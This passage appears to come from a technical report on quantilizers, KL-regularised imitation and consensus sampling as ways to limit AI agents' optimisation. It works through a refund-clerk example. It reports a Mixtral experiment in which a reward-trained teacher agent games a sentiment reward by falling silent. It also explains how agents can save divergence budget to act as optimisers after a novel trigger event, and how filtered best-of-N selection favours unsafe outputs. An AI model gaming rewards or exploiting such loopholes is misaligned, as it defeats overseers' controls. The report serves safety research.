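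The test of totals is much too coarse. With 2,000 decisions on each side, it reliably detects an excess of 1.5 percentage points, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only one percentage point of the imitator's probability. An excess of one point, which the test often misses, could therefore fill the quantilizer's entire selection. Reliably detecting an excess of one in a million would take about 370 billion decisions by clerks and as many by the imitator.

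Even a perfect imitator takes actions missing from the record 3% of the time, which is more than q. If those actions score best, the quantilizer will choose only among them. This need not be a problem, since its expected harm is at most 100 times the clerks' own. But the quantilizer would then take only the actions for which the record provides the least evidence.

### Why more data barely helps an ideal imitator

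Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that even an ideal Bayesian imitator does not fully solve the problem. They study KL-regularised agents, which maximise a reward while keeping their KL divergence from an imitator small. Developers train chat models this way. The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines every computable model of the demonstrator. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits, and gains weight when it predicts the data well.

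One model of the clerks might be "do what the clerks have always done". Another might be "do what the clerks have always done until the first request in Portuguese, then take the highest-scoring action". If the file contains no Portuguese requests, both models fit it equally well. The second has a longer description, so it starts with less weight, but more data without Portuguese requests can't reduce its weight relative to the first.

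The theorem applies this reasoning to any event E that has not happened before. Its proof has five steps.

1. Let π* be a policy that searches for a course of action with a nearly maximal score.
2. For every model of the demonstrator, construct another that behaves identically until E happens and follows π* afterwards.
3. The altered model needs at most Δ extra bits. They describe the score, the event and a target for the search, plus a constant amount of code for the search itself.
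4. The altered model therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so the data don't change this ratio.
5. Adding over all the models, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on models that follow π* after E.

Once E has happened, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it. An agent can therefore follow π* with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.

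The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a short date or count can pick out an event far in the future. At a firm with 10,000 decisions on file, "the billionth decision" is a short description of something that hasn't happened yet. After a billion decisions, "the trillionth decision" is another. A patient agent can copy the imitator until such an event and save its whole KL budget for what follows.

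### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the agent's design kept its total KL divergence from Mixtral within a fixed budget over each 256-token conversation.

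The budgets were 10 and 20 nats, a unit of divergence based on natural logarithms. An agent that always does something the imitator does with probability p diverges from it by at least ln(1/p) nats. A budget of 10 nats is enough for some behaviours with a probability of one in 22,000, and 20 nats for some at one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

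With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of the nats in the first few replies, because Mixtral tends to continue a pattern once it has started. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them on the same strategy, with moderate success.

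Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. In every comparison, it usually preferred the teacher with less reward training.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The two agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

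Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

They also doubt that the teacher keeps saying nothing in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agent's behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's, but they did not measure this.

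The experiment supports only part of the theory. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian. The theoretical argument also relies on nearly optimal policies being simple to describe. The experiment doesn't test that claim, because earning a high reward isn't what makes silence simple. Cohen and colleagues add that both the model and its reward training were too weak to validate the theory directly.

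### From KL budgets to quantilizers

These results concern KL-regularised agents, and applying them to quantilizers takes some further steps that are not in the paper.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A KL limit doesn't cap how much more likely an individual action can become, because it restricts only an average. Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can devote 1% of its decisions to an action that the imitator takes once in 10^400 decisions. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the two methods through Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The infinite-order version depends only on the largest ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the imitator's, and an agent that trades off its score against this version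 is approximately a quantilizer.

The proof still applies because it sets a lower bound on the imitator's probability of following π*. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would follow π* at least once in a million cases, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to once in 10,000. But a search procedure probably takes hundreds of bits to write down, and multiplying 2^(−300) by 100 still gives a negligible probability. The theorem alone is therefore weak evidence against a quantilizer that makes a single choice with a moderate q. The silent teacher would also be less of a problem. If Mixtral fell silent in one conversation in 22,000, a quantilizer that ranked whole conversations and kept the top 1% would do so in at most 0.45% of cases.

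A quantilizer that selects at every step gives much weaker protection, because the caps multiply. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and the imitator takes each step 1% of the time after completing the earlier ones. The imitator would complete the fraud once in 10^20 attempts. If each step scores best at its stage, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% at each step will always complete the fraud. After 46 steps, the combined cap exceeds 2^300. The firm can avoid this by ranking whole plans, so the factor of 100 applies only once.

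In all these examples, the selection makes a remote possibility likely. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators without such an optimiser would probably not cause human extinction.

### Deleting actions

The firm could restrict the imitator to the 412 seen types. The quantilizer would then never choose an unseen action, but the firm would lose the missing mass, the 3% of decisions in which clerks do something new. Many of these new actions are probably sensible responses to unusual requests, which a familiar response may not suit.

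The firm could refer a request to a clerk whenever the imitator draws an unseen action, instead of deleting those actions. It should do this before the quantilizer ranks any actions, which would send about 3% of requests to clerks. If the quantilizer ranked first, it might choose an unseen action every time, and clerks would get every request.

Seen actions can also be dangerous to amplify. If the file contains one fraudulent refund, an imitator that copies observed frequencies repeats it once in 10,000 decisions, and the quantilizer may repeat it in 1% of decisions. The Good-Turing estimate of how often clerks take a typical singleton action was 0.4 in 10,000, so the quantilizer's rate could be 250 times the clerks' rate.

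Truncation removes low-probability actions, whether or not they occur in the record. Suppose the firm drops every type that the imitator gives a probability below 0.05%. If the imitator's frequencies match the file, this removes the 390 types that occur at most four times, which account for 5.2% of decisions. It probably also removes most legitimate new actions, but it keeps Imitator B's database wipe, which has a probability of 0.1%.

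Truncation does make the remaining actions easier to check. At most 2,000 types can have a probability of 0.05% or more, and a sample of about 21,000 imitator decisions has at least a 95% chance of containing all of them. The firm could then label each type once. But for a text model, the firm would have to estimate the probability of each type from samples. The usual settings truncate unlikely tokens, not unlikely types of letter, and a harmful letter can consist entirely of likely tokens.

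The firm could also use an automatic filter, but selecting for high scores may favour unsafe actions that the filter misses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a procedure that samples N outputs, discards those a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score higher than any safe one. The procedure returns an unsafe output 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

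Wachi and colleagues also tested the procedure on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests, sampling up to 256 responses to each from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A separate classifier judged which responses were unsafe. With the same responses and filter, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256 under one reward model, but fell to 6.8% under another. The harm from a filter's mistakes therefore depends on how the score ranks them. Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting how far the selection can depart from the filtered distribution keeps the risk bounded as the number of samples increases, but this can't remove the unsafe outputs that passed the filter.

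### Selecting demonstrations before training

The firm could also select from the human record first and train the imitator on what it selects. Carey tested this on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, ranking human demonstrations by a flawed score and training imitators on the highest-scoring ones. Because the selection happens before training, it amplifies what people did and not the imitator's own errors.

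The drawback is a smaller training set. The top 1% of the firm's file is 100 decisions, so the imitator has to guess much more. In Carey's experiments, these quantilizers outperformed agents that maximised the flawed score on all three tasks. Only one, which controlled a simulated hopping robot and used q = 0.01, clearly outperformed an imitator trained on all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

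### Using the lowest plausible probability

The table shows how Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator could work with three models of the clerks. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks for help the rest of the time.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 60% | 58% | 62% | 58% |
| Store credit | 30% | 33% | 29% | 29% |
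| Refusal | 9.5% | 8.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Free gift | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wiping the database | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asking a clerk | | | | 4.2% |

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human does. Cohen and colleagues (2024) conclude that a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human.

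A similar argument restores the quantilizer's original guarantee. If B(a) is the imitator's probability for an action, then

R(a) ≤ B(a)/q ≤ P(a)/q.

The quantilizer can still keep actions until their probabilities add up to q, as long as the lowest probabilities add up to at least q. In the table they add up to 95.8%, far more than the 1% needed. The quantilizer would have to ask for help only if the models disagreed almost completely. This report derives the extension to quantilizers itself rather than taking it from a published proof.

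Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often over time, but their bound is very loose. Their toy problem had 531,441 candidate models, 17 possible actions and an α of 10^(−14). With equal initial weights on the models, the bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10^50. In practice, the imitator asked only about 487 times, helped by having the true model among its candidates. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask more often. For real demonstrators, α should be well below the true model's initial weight, which they have no general method for estimating.

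Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow only "decently-superhuman performance". In a discussion of their work on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to single tokens, so that behaviour would have to look normal at several scales.

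### Approximations that can run

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, may be a step towards one. They hesitate to recommend this when a mistake could be catastrophic, unless developers have good reason to think the ensemble includes every important hypothesis about the demonstrator. If every model trained on the firm's file assigns the database wipe a probability of 0.1%, the minimum across the ensemble is also 0.1%.

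Disagreement within an ensemble can also fail as a warning. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a method that penalises a learner wherever the ensemble's predictions vary by more than a set threshold. For one type of learner, the variation often stayed below the threshold, so almost everything the learner did earned a positive reward.

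Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that works with any models whose output probabilities are available. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with probability

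(average of the s lowest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

If an attempt fails, the algorithm tries again, and after T failed attempts it returns no answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most T times the average risk of the s safest models.

With s = 1 and T = 1, each output appears with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in the table above. For those three models, the algorithm would decline 4.2% of the time with one attempt and about 0.2% with two, but the second attempt doubles the risk limit. A quantilizer that selects from the algorithm's output would multiply the limit by a further 1/q. With two attempts and q = 0.01, an unacceptable action could be up to 200 times as likely as under the safest model.

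The method requires the models to agree on specific outputs, and they may agree very little on long texts. If two models overlap by 95% at every token, the guaranteed overlap for a 100-token letter is only 0.6%. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained. The firm should therefore apply the method to response codes and have a program write the letter afterwards.

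A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces refusals. When every attempt has failed, one version of its algorithm randomly either declines or returns one of the rejected candidates. This could put actions that the models disagreed about back into a quantilizer's base distribution.
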